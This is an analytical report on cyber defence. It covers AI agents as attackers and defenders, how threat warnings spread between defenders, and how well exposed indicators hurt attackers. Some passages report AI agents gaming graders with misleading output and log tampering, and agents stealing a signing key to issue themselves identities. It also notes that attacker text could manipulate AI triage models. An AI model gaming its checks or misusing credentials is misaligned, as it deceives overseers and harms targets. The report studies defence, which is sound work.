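| Healthcare and government | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min | 32 minutes |
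| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min | did not detect the actual attack |

On the healthcare and government network, both defenders kept the attacker out completely, but only Claude Opus 4.6 did so by detecting the attack. The monitoring system had raised 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes, and 16 minutes later Claude Opus 4.6 had blocked the attacker's address at the firewalls and mail servers. alias2-mini was watching the wrong part of the network and had written rules for Windows techniques while the attacker used Linux tools. The attacker still failed because strong passwords and limits on repeated logins were in place before the exercise began. The outcome was the same for this network, but it would have been very different for any other targets, because only Claude Opus 4.6 had an address and a description of the attack to pass on.

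On the technology firm's network, by contrast, alias2-mini detected the attacker much sooner than the larger model did, but it left factory passwords in place on the monitoring system and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. The firm lost as many machines as it had with no defender. Even so, a different firm would probably have learned more from this defeat, which produced a warning after 20 minutes, than from alias2-mini's victory on the other network, which went unnoticed.

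Each pairing had only one defended run, and agents vary from run to run. The improvement on the healthcare and government network is also smaller than it looks in the table. The undefended attacker needed several sessions to take over that network and got only 3 machines in the first, which lasted about four hours. The defended run, in which the attacker got none, was of similar length. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stopped the defended runs because the attacker had stopped making progress.

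The experiments do show how noisy a capable agent can be. On the technology firm's network, Claude Opus 4.6 as defender counted 6,192 attempts to guess passwords. An attacker who wanted to keep a method working against the next 499 targets would have to behave quite differently, and scores from undefended ranges don't show how many break-ins would still succeed under that constraint.

### Attackers that vary their behaviour

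Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to become harder to detect. Detection relies on repetition. Human intruders settle into habits that defenders can learn, and conventional malware runs the same code everywhere. An agent can write new code for each target and change its tactics during an attack, so that no action recurs often enough to become a signature or stands out enough to cross an anomaly threshold. The report's evidence includes PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025 and that prompts a language model to rewrite its source code every hour. Agents can also hide among the growing number of legitimate AI agents that companies use to run their networks.

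The Hugging Face intrusion is partial evidence against this expectation. Its agents improvised constantly, but to work together they needed a common message format, a shared scrambling key and shared file storage, and these did repeat. The key made the logs readable, and the storage account helped connect the two investigations. Agents working alone would not need to share any of these, but they also couldn't use each other's discoveries.

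Mittelsteadt and colleagues also warn that attackers may divide an operation among several AI models and cloud services, so that no provider sees the whole of it, and that they may run sophisticated attacks on many organisations at once. Security teams now manage their alerts by carefully examining the few attacks that look skilled and spending little effort on the rest, which stops working if most attacks look skilled.

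The report proposes, among other remedies, giving legitimate agents verifiable identities so that defenders can separate their traffic from everyone else's, which would help reduce false alarms. This would have been relevant at OpenAI, where many agents shared a single credential for Artifactory. But the identities are reliable only while the system's secrets are secure. At Hugging Face, the agents stole a signing key and issued themselves valid identity tokens.

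Another remedy is automated triage, in which AI models filter, rank and interpret alerts. If a model read all 10,100 daily alerts in the example, discarding 99% of the false ones and keeping 90% of the real ones, about 190 would remain, nearly half of them genuine. The analysts could review them all, and would see 89 real attacks a day instead of two. Triage would help most with blocked attempts, since a model can examine the alerts that no analyst has time for.

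Hugging Face's experience shows that AI triage can find a serious intrusion, but that a correct finding doesn't help if nobody gets the page. Letting a model read text that an attacker may have written is also risky. In the runs OpenAI reviewed, agents sometimes tried to fool the automated graders by printing misleading output or tampering with their message logs. None of the attempts OpenAI saw altered the logs its graders and monitors relied on, but an attacker could try the same tricks on a triage model.

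Decoys avoid much of the sorting problem. A decoy, or honeypot, is a system that looks like a worthwhile target but does no real work. Employees and customers have no reason to use it, so almost any contact deserves attention. Defenders can watch an attacker who breaks in without losing anything. The spam-fed virtual machines that Boggs, Du and Stolfo left vulnerable worked this way. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund decoys designed to attract AI agents, and want operators of existing decoys to start collecting data on agents now. The results could be shared through an exchange they propose for AI companies and other providers.

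A few decoys can greatly reduce the chance of a break-in when an attacker picks targets blindly. If 25 decoys are mixed among 500 real targets, an attacker working through the list in random order will on average hit the first decoy at about the 20th attempt. If that contact ended the campaign at once, an attacker with a 1% chance at each real target would have roughly a one in six chance of breaking in first, whereas one who could finish the list would almost certainly succeed somewhere. As with any warning, the benefit shrinks if the attacker moves faster than the warning spreads.

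Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys and skip them. The arithmetic assumes that attackers choose targets at random, but a group that wants turbine designs from 30 particular firms would never come across a decoy posing as another firm. It might still find a decoy inside one of those firms' networks, such as a database of fake drawings that no engineer ever opens.

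## How fast and how far a warning travels between defenders

After defenders detect and identify an attack, a warning helps other targets only if it reaches them before the attacker does. The time available depends on how fast the attacker moves. Worms leave defenders the least time because every infected machine starts attacking others, so the number of attempts per minute keeps rising.

### How quickly defenders have to stop a worm

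On 19 July 2001 the Code-Red worm began breaking into web servers through a flaw in Microsoft's server software. It infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, at up to 2,000 a minute. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated outbreaks like this one to find how quickly defenders would have to react to contain them.

They used a standard model of epidemics. If $i$ is the infected fraction of all vulnerable machines, then

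$$\frac{di}{dt}=\beta\, i\,(1-i),$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which one infected machine finds vulnerable ones. Code-Red chose targets at random from the $2^{32}$ possible internet addresses, so a machine that tries $r$ addresses a second finds one of the $N$ vulnerable machines at a rate of $\beta=rN/2^{32}$. With ten tries a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, that is one every 20 minutes. The number of infected machines then grows about twentyfold an hour until victims become scarce.

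Moore and colleagues compared two responses to an internet worm. In address blocking, defenders identify each infected machine and everyone else refuses traffic from its address. In content filtering, defenders identify a recognisable piece of the worm's code and everyone refuses traffic that contains it. The reaction time covers detecting the worm, spreading the warning and switching on the block. The researchers first assumed that every machine on the internet received the warning at the same time. They counted a response as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95% of simulated outbreaks.

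Address blocking met that standard only with a reaction time below 20 minutes, the average time an infected machine takes to find its next victim. Defenders who react faster than that cut off the typical machine before it infects another, so the outbreak dies out. If they are slower, the worm keeps growing, and with a reaction time of two hours it infected every vulnerable machine within the day. Content filtering worked with any reaction time under two hours. The worm spread freely until the filter was in place, but a single description of its code then stopped every copy, including those on machines that nobody had identified.

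The difference between address blocking and content filtering also matters in slower campaigns. A warning about one address protects other targets only from that address, while a warning about something all the attempts share protects them from the rest of the campaign. In the invented invoice campaign, every copy of the malware looked up the same domain, so blocking that domain worked more like content filtering. An attacker can remove this advantage by varying what the attempts share. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm that kept rewriting itself might need a separate description for every infected machine, in which case content filtering would do no better than address blocking.

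Faster worms leave defenders far less time. If a worm tries 100 addresses a second instead of 10, defenders have to block addresses within 3 minutes or filter content within 18 to keep it to 10% of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering has to start within about 2 minutes.

All these figures assume that the warning reaches everyone. Moore and colleagues dropped that assumption and placed content filters on a map of the internet's networks as they stood in July 2001, keeping the two-hour reaction time. With filters at the borders of three quarters of customer networks, Code-Red still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because nearly all traffic between other networks passed through those providers. But even with filters at the 100 largest providers, a worm that tried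 100 addresses a second still infected at least 18%. Reacting faster made no difference, since the worm spread along the few routes that bypassed the filters.

A phishing campaign doesn't speed up with each success, so its targets usually have more time than this.

### Tracing a warning through 30 security vendors

Delays in sharing are hard to measure from outside because few defenders publish when they learned of an indicator and from whom. Galloway, Chang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026) by planting their own indicators and tracking where they appeared.

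The researchers wrote harmless programs that imitated a keylogger, which is malware that records what someone types, and sent a different one to each of 30 security vendors. Some vendors make antivirus software. Others run platforms that collect and distribute threat intelligence, or sandboxes, which run a suspicious file on an isolated machine and record what it does. When a vendor ran its program, the program looked up a name under a domain they controlled. The name contained a code unique to that run and a scrambled description of the machine. The program also left a copy of itself marked with that run's code.

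This let the researchers follow each program from company to company. If the original ran, the vendor had analysed it. If the copy ran on a different company's machine, somebody had passed it on. If a computer looked up the name without running anything, only the indicator had been shared. The researchers also kept checking whether several blocklists and domain-lookup services had blocked their domains, and whether the registrar that sold them the domains had suspended any.

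Vendors analysed 20 of the 30 programs, and the first analysis almost always came within half an hour. Only 17% of vendors shared what they found. Domain names spread much further than the programs, but more than half of the indicators each vendor produced stayed with that vendor. Most of what did spread went through four central vendors that take in material from others and pass it on.

Delays at single companies held up everyone downstream. One antivirus company took about two days to send a submitted program to a central vendor, and that handoff set off a burst of analysis elsewhere. About half of all recorded runs came more than three days after submission. The researchers estimate that sharing delays lengthened the time to a block or takedown by up to 20%.

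The researchers repeated the experiment with the same program packed, meaning compressed and encrypted inside another program, and then with a packed copy of WinRAR, an ordinary tool for compressing files. They used nine domains, one for each type of vendor in each experiment. The table shows how long it took before at least one of the services they checked blocked each domain, and before the registrar suspended it. "None" means this had not happened after 90 days.

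| Program | Sent to | First block | Takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Threat intelligence platforms | 1 hour | 10 days |
| Plain | Antivirus companies | 2 days | None |
| Plain | Sandbox services | 1 day | None |
| Packed | Threat intelligence platforms | 1 hour | None |
| Packed | Antivirus companies | None | 11 days |
| Packed | Sandbox services | None | 8 days |
| Packed WinRAR | Threat intelligence platforms | 1 hour | 9 days |
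| Packed WinRAR | Antivirus companies | None | 11 days |
| Packed WinRAR | Sandbox services | None | 8 days |

Galloway and colleagues summarise the results by saying that domains were often blocked within 24 hours and taken down after 8 to 11 days. That summary is fair, but it omits the four domains that no service blocked, which stayed usable until the registrar suspended them more than a week later. All three domains that went to threat intelligence platforms were on at least one blocklist within an hour. The lag therefore depended heavily on who received the program first, and a company that has just fought off an attack may not know which vendor will pass its sample on.

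If an attacker makes 20 attempts a day, each with a 1% chance of success, a block after one day allows 20 attempts and an 18% chance of at least one success. A takedown after ten days allows 200 attempts and an 87% chance.

Security products also flagged the malicious files far more often than the domains behind them. On VirusTotal, which checks files and web addresses against dozens of security products, an average of 27.5 products flagged each program as malicious, about three flagged the full web address it contacted, and about one flagged the domain. An attacker who recompiled the malware would have escaped the file warnings and could have kept using a domain that most of those products did not flag.

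Vendors ran the keylogger 35% less often when it was packed, although more products flagged it. The products seem to have been reacting to the packing itself, since about as many flagged a packed copy of WinRAR. Blocking a file because it looks packed protects the product's own customer well enough, but unless someone unpacks and runs the file, nobody learns which domain to warn others about.

Some attackers try to stop security companies from learning enough to issue a warning. Galloway and colleagues searched 90 days of VirusTotal uploads for three internet addresses that vendors had used to analyse the researchers' programs, and found 874 files containing them. Most of these files were probably malware that checks whether it is running at a security company and, if so, does nothing. A public list of such addresses has circulated for years. The researchers calculated that if their own programs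 had done nothing when run from the listed addresses, a quarter fewer vendors would have received the extracted intelligence.

The 17% is only about five of 30 companies, so even if those 30 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 35%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers could use only free services. Paid sandboxes usually analyse files in private, which probably means less sharing. All nine domains came from one registrar, and some registrars are much less willing to suspend domains. On the other hand, each program displayed a notice that it was part of a study, so an analyst who looked closely had little reason to raise the alarm. The study measured time from when a vendor received the file, which leaves out the time it takes in a real attack for someone to notice the attempt and send in the file.

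### How many defenders receive the same warning

A block protects only the people who use the service that applies it. The most thorough measurement of how far warnings spread between defenders is now old. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) collected 47 feeds (lists that their providers keep updating) of suspicious internet addresses every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. It sorted the feeds by what the addresses had supposedly done, such as scanning for weak machines, guessing passwords or sending spam, and counted how many addresses appeared in more than one feed of the same kind.

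Most addresses appeared in only one threat intelligence feed. This was true of 73% of addresses used for scanning, 88% of those used for password guessing and over 97% of the rest. Feeds of file hashes overlapped even less. Overlap was similarly low in data from 2016, so the result was not limited to one year.

Li and colleagues also used a block of more than 16 million unused internet addresses to measure how much of the real scanning activity the feeds captured. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so anyone who tries many of them is almost certainly scanning. Over three months, 20.7 million addresses did so. All the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them, and only about 10% of the scanners that had tried at least 10,000 of the unused addresses in a day. For the scanners they listed, the typical delay was one to three days, and nearly nine in the slowest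 feed.

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading threat intelligence vendors, which charge several hundred thousand dollars a year. The comparison was possible only because one of the researchers was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators, depending on type, appeared in both sets. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second did so on average more than a month after the first. That average is based on only 44 shared indicators from six years of data, so it is weak evidence of the typical delay. The comparison also covered only the part of each vendor's products that the organisation subscribed to.

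The more recent *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lack of repetition in public data. It examined about six million records, published between 2014 and 2023 by ten sources in STIX, the usual standard format for threat information. Only 4.1% of the data duplicated something from another provider. Web addresses were published sooner than in the older studies, with 72% out on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal. File signatures came much later. The data averaged only 2,063 distinct records a day, while one testing institute alone registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily.

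In the same study, only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that a security product could apply automatically to detect an attack, and more than half described the threat in ordinary prose. In the invented campaign, a description of how the malware behaved protected the ninth firm after every address and hash had changed. The standard allows for that kind of information, but hardly anyone included it.

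Open membership alone doesn't solve the problem either. During the pandemic, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share information about criminals exploiting the crisis. According to *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022), the coalition mostly repackaged what the industry already had. It checked domains against VirusTotal before listing them, and many that members had submitted failed the check. This sensibly reduced the risk of blocking innocent websites, but it favoured threats that other companies had already recognised. At most 3.6% of the final blocklist was related to COVID-19, but the volunteers contributed more new information in that part. Existing abuse-detection systems had already identified only 25.1% of the COVID-related domains when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole blocklist.

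### What low overlap shows

Low overlap between threat feeds does not prove that each feed misses nearly everything. If two vendors had each drawn at random from the same pool of hostile addresses, the share of one vendor's list that the other also has would estimate how much of the pool the other has seen. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. In a comparison covering five months of 2018, the larger of the two paid vendors listed 13% of the smaller one's indicators, and the smaller listed 1.3% of the larger one's. If both lists were random draws, the larger vendor would have seen about 13% of the pool and the smaller about 1.3%.

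But each vendor sees mainly what happens to its own customers, so its list isn't a random sample. Two vendors with customers in different countries could each cover their own territory well and still share almost no entries. Conversely, if both vendors mostly catch the noisiest attackers, their lists will overlap more than their coverage of all attackers would justify. The comparison with unused addresses is therefore more informative than any overlap figure, although it covers only scanning, the least targeted thing attackers do.

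Two lists with little or nothing in common can both be correct, so low overlap is not evidence that either is wrong. A customer who buys both gets few duplicates. Comparisons of published lists also leave out the protection that vendors deliver automatically inside their products without publishing it.

An indicator published in one feed seldom turns up in another. Bouwman and Griffioen's study quotes a senior director at CrowdStrike, a large security company, as claiming that attackers detected on one machine have to scrap all their infrastructure. Sharing alone would force them to do so only if the warning reached other vendors' customers. Yet for the 22 groups that both market leaders followed, at least 96% of indicators were in only one vendor's reports. Attackers might still abandon everything as a precaution, but in most cases they could have kept attacking the other vendor's customers.

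Successive warnings therefore tend to reach the same subscribers, as in the earlier example where the same half of the firms received every warning.

### Why organisations keep warnings to themselves

How fast and how far warnings travel depends partly on analysts' time. Writing a useful warning takes time, and the analyst usually has other alerts waiting. A bank analyst interviewed for Bouwman and colleagues' 2020 study said that a colleague at another bank would send a few indicators or a short note because there was no time for more. Receiving warnings takes time too. The head of one internet provider's security team said that a paid feed had negative value because staff spent their days investigating its false alarms.

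Bad indicators can also do damage. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox in feeds of supposedly hostile machines, and a company that blocked them automatically could have cut off its own staff from those services. Careful recipients therefore check before they block, which adds to the lag. The customers in the 2020 interviews cared much more about sparing their analysts false alarms than about missing attacks, so they preferred small, selective feeds. That preference may well be rational for each customer, but it gives vendors little reason to improve coverage.

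Defenders have a security reason to keep warnings secret, since an attacker who sees a domain on a public list knows that it has been found. Vendors screen their customers partly to prevent this, and investigators who want to keep watching an intruder stay quiet for the same reason. Warnings can also leak by accident. When Galloway and colleagues' domain names spread through the central vendors, companies looked some of them up more than 100 times a day, and a real attacker watching the domain's traffic could have noticed.

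Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep their data secret. The high-end vendors in the 2020 study charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and their licences forbade customers to pass the data on. A vendor would have trouble charging such prices if its indicators circulated freely within a day. Galloway and colleagues note that a company can make its feed exclusive by delaying what it shares, while other defenders wait to block the threat. Smaller firms can't afford these feeds, though their experience would often be useful to large firms. A team leader at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that warnings from other companies in the sector quite often arrived before those from paid vendors.

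Bono's argument about underinvestment also applies here, since each company has a reason to take warnings and give none. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit association of security companies, deals with this by requiring members to contribute. Members submit indicators with some context through a shared system that scores the submissions, and a company must maintain a minimum score to keep receiving what the others submit. Members also share unpublished research under embargo, so that competitors can protect their customers before the attacker reads about it.

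Such an arrangement is attractive because a handful of companies can reach many targets, much like the largest internet providers in the worm simulations. Suppose ten members each protect a different 5% of the 500 engineering firms. A member that keeps a discovery to itself protects only its own 25 firms, but sharing it can protect 250. This helps with free riding among vendors, but it doesn't help the 250 firms that aren't customers of any member.

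### The American sharing law in December 2026

Companies also worry that a warning could get them into legal trouble. It might contain personal data, reveal a breach to customers who then sue, or look like collusion if it goes to a competitor. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses these fears. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the act exempts companies that share threat information from antitrust liability and from liability for disclosing personal information related to a threat. It also exempts the shared information from freedom-of-information requests, and sharing does not waive a company's claims to trade secrets or legal privilege.

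Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years and has since renewed it only for months at a time. The law lapsed on 1 October 2025 during a government shutdown, was renewed in November, and lapsed again briefly in early 2026 before Congress extended it to the end of September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports the latest extension, which is part of a temporary funding measure and ends on 11 December 2026.

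The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 3 December the Senate's majority leader took a first step towards a package that could combine government funding with the defence bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that negotiations were continuing and that the text might be released over the weekend. On 5 December the law was in force but due to expire in six days.

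Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's indicator exchange, depends on the same law, and the protections for companies that send it indicators also expire on 11 December. The House bill would require the government to keep the ability to share indicators in real time. Gold Eagle, a newer Treasury Department clearinghouse meant to help companies and agencies find and patch flaws quickly, also depends on the law. Industry groups told House leaders in July that a lapse would put the whole programme at risk.

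It is less clear how much a lapse in the law would slow warnings. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says that the gap in autumn 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections, as it did, and a permanent end could reduce sharing more. But most of the vendors in Galloway and colleagues' experiment passed nothing on, even though they had no victim to embarrass and no customer data to protect.

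## What attackers lose when their addresses, domains and malware are exposed

A warning protects other targets only while the attacker keeps using what it describes. In the invented campaign, the criminal group escaped the forum's list of indicators by rebuilding, but its malware's behavior still revealed it at the ninth firm. Security analysts often rank indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to replace. David Bianco, a security researcher, published the best-known ranking, the pyramid of pain, in 2013.

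### The pyramid of pain

The table gives the six levels as Paine describes them, starting with the easiest to replace.

| Level | Example | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | The fingerprint of an infected invoice | Recompile the file or change a few bytes |
| Internet addresses | The server that sends the malware its instructions | Rent another server, and edit the malware if it contains the address |
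| Domain names | A name one letter away from a supplier's | Find and register another convincing name |
| Network and machine traces | The rhythm at which malware contacts its server | Rewrite part of the malware |
| Tools | Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing defences that attackers also use | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
| Tactics and techniques | Using a stolen password to plant a script in a victim's mail program, which runs when the program next opens | Work out a different way to attack |

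*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) advises defenders to aim for the top of the pyramid, because attackers lose more when they are detected at higher levels. But the indicators that last longest are also the hardest to find. A computer can calculate a file's hash in an instant, while describing a technique may take a long investigation of one or more break-ins. Paine found fewer indicators at each higher level on AlienVault, an open exchange for threat intelligence, except for domain names.

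Attackers can also make the lower levels harder to discover. An analyst can read a server's address if the malware contains it as plain text. When the malware keeps the address only in memory, or calculates a new domain whenever it needs one, the analyst has to capture the memory or reconstruct the calculation.

Durable indicators are less precise, too. A hash identifies one file and almost never causes a false alarm. A remote administration tool may belong to an intruder or to the company's own support staff, so its presence is weak evidence of an attack unless it turns up on the wrong machine or at three in the morning. Analysts compensate by combining weak signs that would rarely occur together by chance. Paine adds that the exact relationship between pain, durability and precision still needs research. The pyramid is a ranking based on experience, and it doesn't quantify the pain at any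 level.

The pyramid's order can also be wrong in a particular case. According to The Hacker News' *83% of Ivanti EPMM Exploits Linked to Single IP on Bulletproof Hosting* (2026), the threat intelligence firm GreyNoise recorded 417 attempts to exploit a newly announced flaw in software for managing mobile devices between 1 and 9 February 2026. Of these, 346 came from a single address. Traffic from that address used more than 300 user-agent strings, the lines of text with which a browser identifies itself to a website. The pyramid places such network traces two levels above addresses, yet the attacker changed the strings constantly and kept the address.

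That makes sense given how much effort each change would have taken. Software can pick a new line of text for every request. The attacker also had little reason to fear a takedown of the address, because it belonged to a "bulletproof" hosting company, the kind that ignores complaints. Blocking that address would have stopped five out of six of the attempts GreyNoise saw, as well as the same machine's attacks on three other products.

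### How long indicators stay useful

An indicator can stay useful for a long time even if attackers can easily replace it. Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, studied two years of records from the security centre of a company with more than 300,000 employees. Only 5,789 of the company's roughly 14 million indicators ever matched anything on its systems. For most types, the indicators that matched usually did so soon after they were created, but about 30% took longer to match for the first time, in many cases more than a year.

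File hashes went longer between matches than internet addresses did, and the study recommends monitoring hashes for longer. This seems to conflict with the pyramid, where hashes are the most fragile level. The likely explanation is that old copies of a file keep circulating with the same hash after the attacker has switched to a new version, whereas an address passes to someone else.

Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, proposed a formula for this ageing, for use in MISP, a free platform on which organisations share threat information. An indicator starts with a base score $B$ that reflects how far the recipient trusts its source, and the score then falls with the time $t$ since anyone last saw it:

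$$\text{score}=B\left(1-\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{1/\delta}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the age at which the indicator expires and $\delta$ sets the shape of the decline. If an address expires after seven days and $\delta$ is one third, it keeps 88% of its score after three and a half days and 37% after six.

The slow start and fast finish follow from how Iklody and colleagues expect attackers to behave. When a warning first goes out, the attacker is probably still using the address. As more members of the community block it, the attack stops working and the attacker has to move to another address. The internet provider may then give the old address to an innocent customer, who would be harmed by the block. Users choose $\tau$ and $\delta$, though, so the formula reflects an assumption that blocking drives attackers away and isn't evidence that it does.

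### A year of government network records

The US government acts on the same assumption on a larger scale. Since 2018 US Cyber Command, the military's cyber arm, has published foreign governments' malware on VirusTotal, partly to "impose costs" on them. The reasoning is that exposure helps defenders detect an attacker, who must then spend limited money and staff time on new infrastructure and tools. That leaves less for attacks, and may eventually make the attacker less willing to attack.

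In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) tested an early step in this chain, whether attackers abandon a resource after a vendor publishes it. An organisation that monitors several government networks had recorded the addresses, domains and file hashes in their traffic, but not the content of messages, from September 2023 to September 2024. It searched these records for indicators from two leading threat intelligence vendors, one of which had published 12 million during that period and the other 224 million. Because the records went back a year, the researchers could see when an address was active before anyone had published it.

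The search produced 1.04 billion sightings, or matches between an indicator and the traffic. The researchers narrowed the data to 248,261 indicators by keeping those that the vendors rated malicious with high confidence, removing known harmless scanners, and counting only sightings within 50 days before or after publication.

Of these indicators, 81% had no sightings after publication. The median first sighting came 34 days before publication and the median last sighting 27 days before. Activity on the first vendor's indicators peaked about 30 days before its customers received them. Only 1.2% of indicators had all their sightings after publication, when a customer could have caught each one as it happened. A customer who had stored a month of traffic could still use the rest to look for past break-ins, but not to prevent them.

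These results mostly reflect internet addresses supplied by the first vendor. That vendor supplied 99.6% of the indicators that matched, and 99% of all matches were internet addresses. The second vendor supplied mainly file hashes, which network monitors rarely see because most traffic is now encrypted. Only 893 of its indicators matched. The median last sighting of its indicators came two days before publication, but only 9.6% of them were seen afterwards, compared with 19% of the first vendor's.

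The researchers also fitted a statistical model that compared each indicator with itself before and after publication, while allowing for anything that affected all indicators on the same day. In this model, the chance of a sighting on a given day was 3.2 percentage points lower after publication. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the fall is much larger, from about 21% to about 5%. Publication explained only about 8% of the variation in the model in whether an indicator was seen on a given day.

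### Why the study can't settle the cause

Sightings were already falling well before publication, so some further decline was to be expected. If attackers used each address for one week and then moved on for their own reasons, and a vendor published every address a month later, sightings would be rarer after publication even if no attacker read the vendor's feed. The model controls for fixed differences between indicators and for events that affect all of them, but it can't control for each indicator's own decline over time.

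The publication date may also be the wrong date to test. The first vendor told its customers when some of its indicators had appeared on free public blocklists, which Bouwman and colleagues found was typically about 30 days before the vendor published them. An attacker who watched the free lists could have learned of the exposure then, at about the time that activity peaked. Some attackers who seem to have left before exposure could have been responding to the free lists. It is equally possible that the lists picked up the addresses when they were busiest, and that the attackers would have left anyway.

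A vendor could distinguish between these explanations by publishing a random half of its new indicators, withholding the rest, and comparing how long attackers kept using each half. The study notes ethical and commercial objections, since customers would go without warnings they had paid for. Delaying a random selection by a day or two would do less harm, but it would reveal nothing about attackers who had stopped using the indicators a month earlier.

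The researchers also could not check whether each sighting was a real attack. They argue that false matches should be unrelated to the publication date, and so would blur the pattern without creating it. But an infected machine may keep contacting a domain after the attacker has abandoned it, so sightings can make the domain look active for longer than it was.

### Attackers who move before anyone exposes them

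Bouwman and colleagues offer two interpretations of their result. Publication may come too late to harm attackers, or the threat of exposure may already burden them, because they expect it and keep moving to new infrastructure to avoid it.

Lateness may not be the only reason that published warnings do attackers little harm. The study includes 92 domains registered less than 50 days before publication, and their median last sighting came 28 days after it. Customers could therefore have blocked many of these domains while they were still in use, but publication evidently didn't force the attackers to drop them at once. This evidence is weak, because the sample is small and infected machines may have kept contacting some domains that the attackers had already abandoned. Still, it suggests that an early warning can protect the people who receive it without depriving the attacker of the domain.

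If the second reading is right, attackers who face constant blocking should move fastest, and some evidence supports this. Among indicators that the vendors linked to financial crime, the median first sighting was 16 days before publication and the median last sighting was 12 days before, a gap of four days. For espionage the gap was 20 days, though that figure comes from just 16 indicators. The paper also cites a 2016 study of spammers, who have routinely faced blocklists for decades. In that study, spammers used 66% of abusive addresses for a single day.

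If attackers do move because they expect exposure, the threat intelligence industry as a whole makes their work harder, in a way that can't be seen by studying any single warning. Everyone benefits, including companies that buy no threat intelligence. This effect would disappear if vendors stopped publishing, whereas under the first reading attackers would hardly notice.

But an address can be short-lived for other reasons. Owners clean up hijacked computers and internet providers reassign addresses, whether or not anyone has published them. Frequent moves are also weak evidence that moving is hard, since attackers may move often because it is easy.

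Residential proxy networks have made it easier to change address. They pass their customers' traffic through devices in other people's homes, so an attack seems to come from an ordinary household. The operators of the Kimwolf botnet took over more than two million Android devices, mostly TV boxes, and used them for this. A customer can change address without renting a server, and a defender who blocks the old address may cut off an innocent household. Paine notes that proxies and similar services spare attackers the trouble of changing address. An attacker who already pays for one therefore loses almost nothing when an address, the second level of the pyramid, is blocked.

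If an attacker replaces all infrastructure after every attempt, successful or not, blocking the addresses and domains used in a failed attempt doesn't make attacks on other targets harder, but every attempt costs more. Suppose an attacker has $5,000, and an attempt costs $1 with reused infrastructure or $10 with new infrastructure. The attacker can make 5,000 attempts by reusing infrastructure, but only 500 by replacing it each time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts still give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If each has a 0.1% chance, replacing infrastructure every time cuts the chance of at least one success from 99.3% to 39%.

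These prices are invented. To choose between the two readings, researchers would need real prices, or a count of how many attacks a group gives up because rebuilding takes time and money. Traffic records contain neither. The study does show that the first vendor's warnings about addresses usually came too late to block the activity its customers had already seen. It is still not known whether the attackers using those addresses lost anything by abandoning them early.

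### Takedowns and the ARTEX hacking tool

Takedowns protect even targets that never receive a warning. But the cybercrime research that Bouwman and colleagues review found that criminals tend to quickly replace the addresses and domains they lose, and that takedowns hindered the crime but did not end it. The paper also cites a Columbia University student report, based on interviews and earlier literature, which found that none of the groups it studied had stopped operating because of public exposure. Some may have become more sophisticated.

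Counting what is still running after a takedown doesn't measure the takedown's effect, because the count might have been higher or lower without it. The removal of ARTEX in October 2026 shows how hard that effect is to judge. ARTEX is a free program in which AI agents plan and carry out a break-in after an operator sets the goal. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it within weeks. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike linked it to a breach at a South Korean finance company, and the developer withdrew the code the next day.

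By then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 forks (copies of the project that they could develop themselves), according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). An English translation went up on the day of the removal.

On 4 December, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported that researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators control the agents, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the takedown. The researchers had searched data from an internet-wide crawl between 1 June and 24 November for the icon that every version of the console displays in a browser tab. According to the article, the takedown was supposed to slow ARTEX down, but the opposite happened.

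Most of the 7,596 consoles were probably new installations rather than old ones that had gone unnoticed. The researchers searched the whole period for the same icon, so they would have recognised a console in August as easily as one in November, provided the crawler had visited it. The crawler might have started checking ARTEX's usual port more often once the tool became notorious, and about three quarters of the consoles used that port. But old consoles found this way would tend to be ones that stay online for a long time, and the median console was reachable for only eight days.

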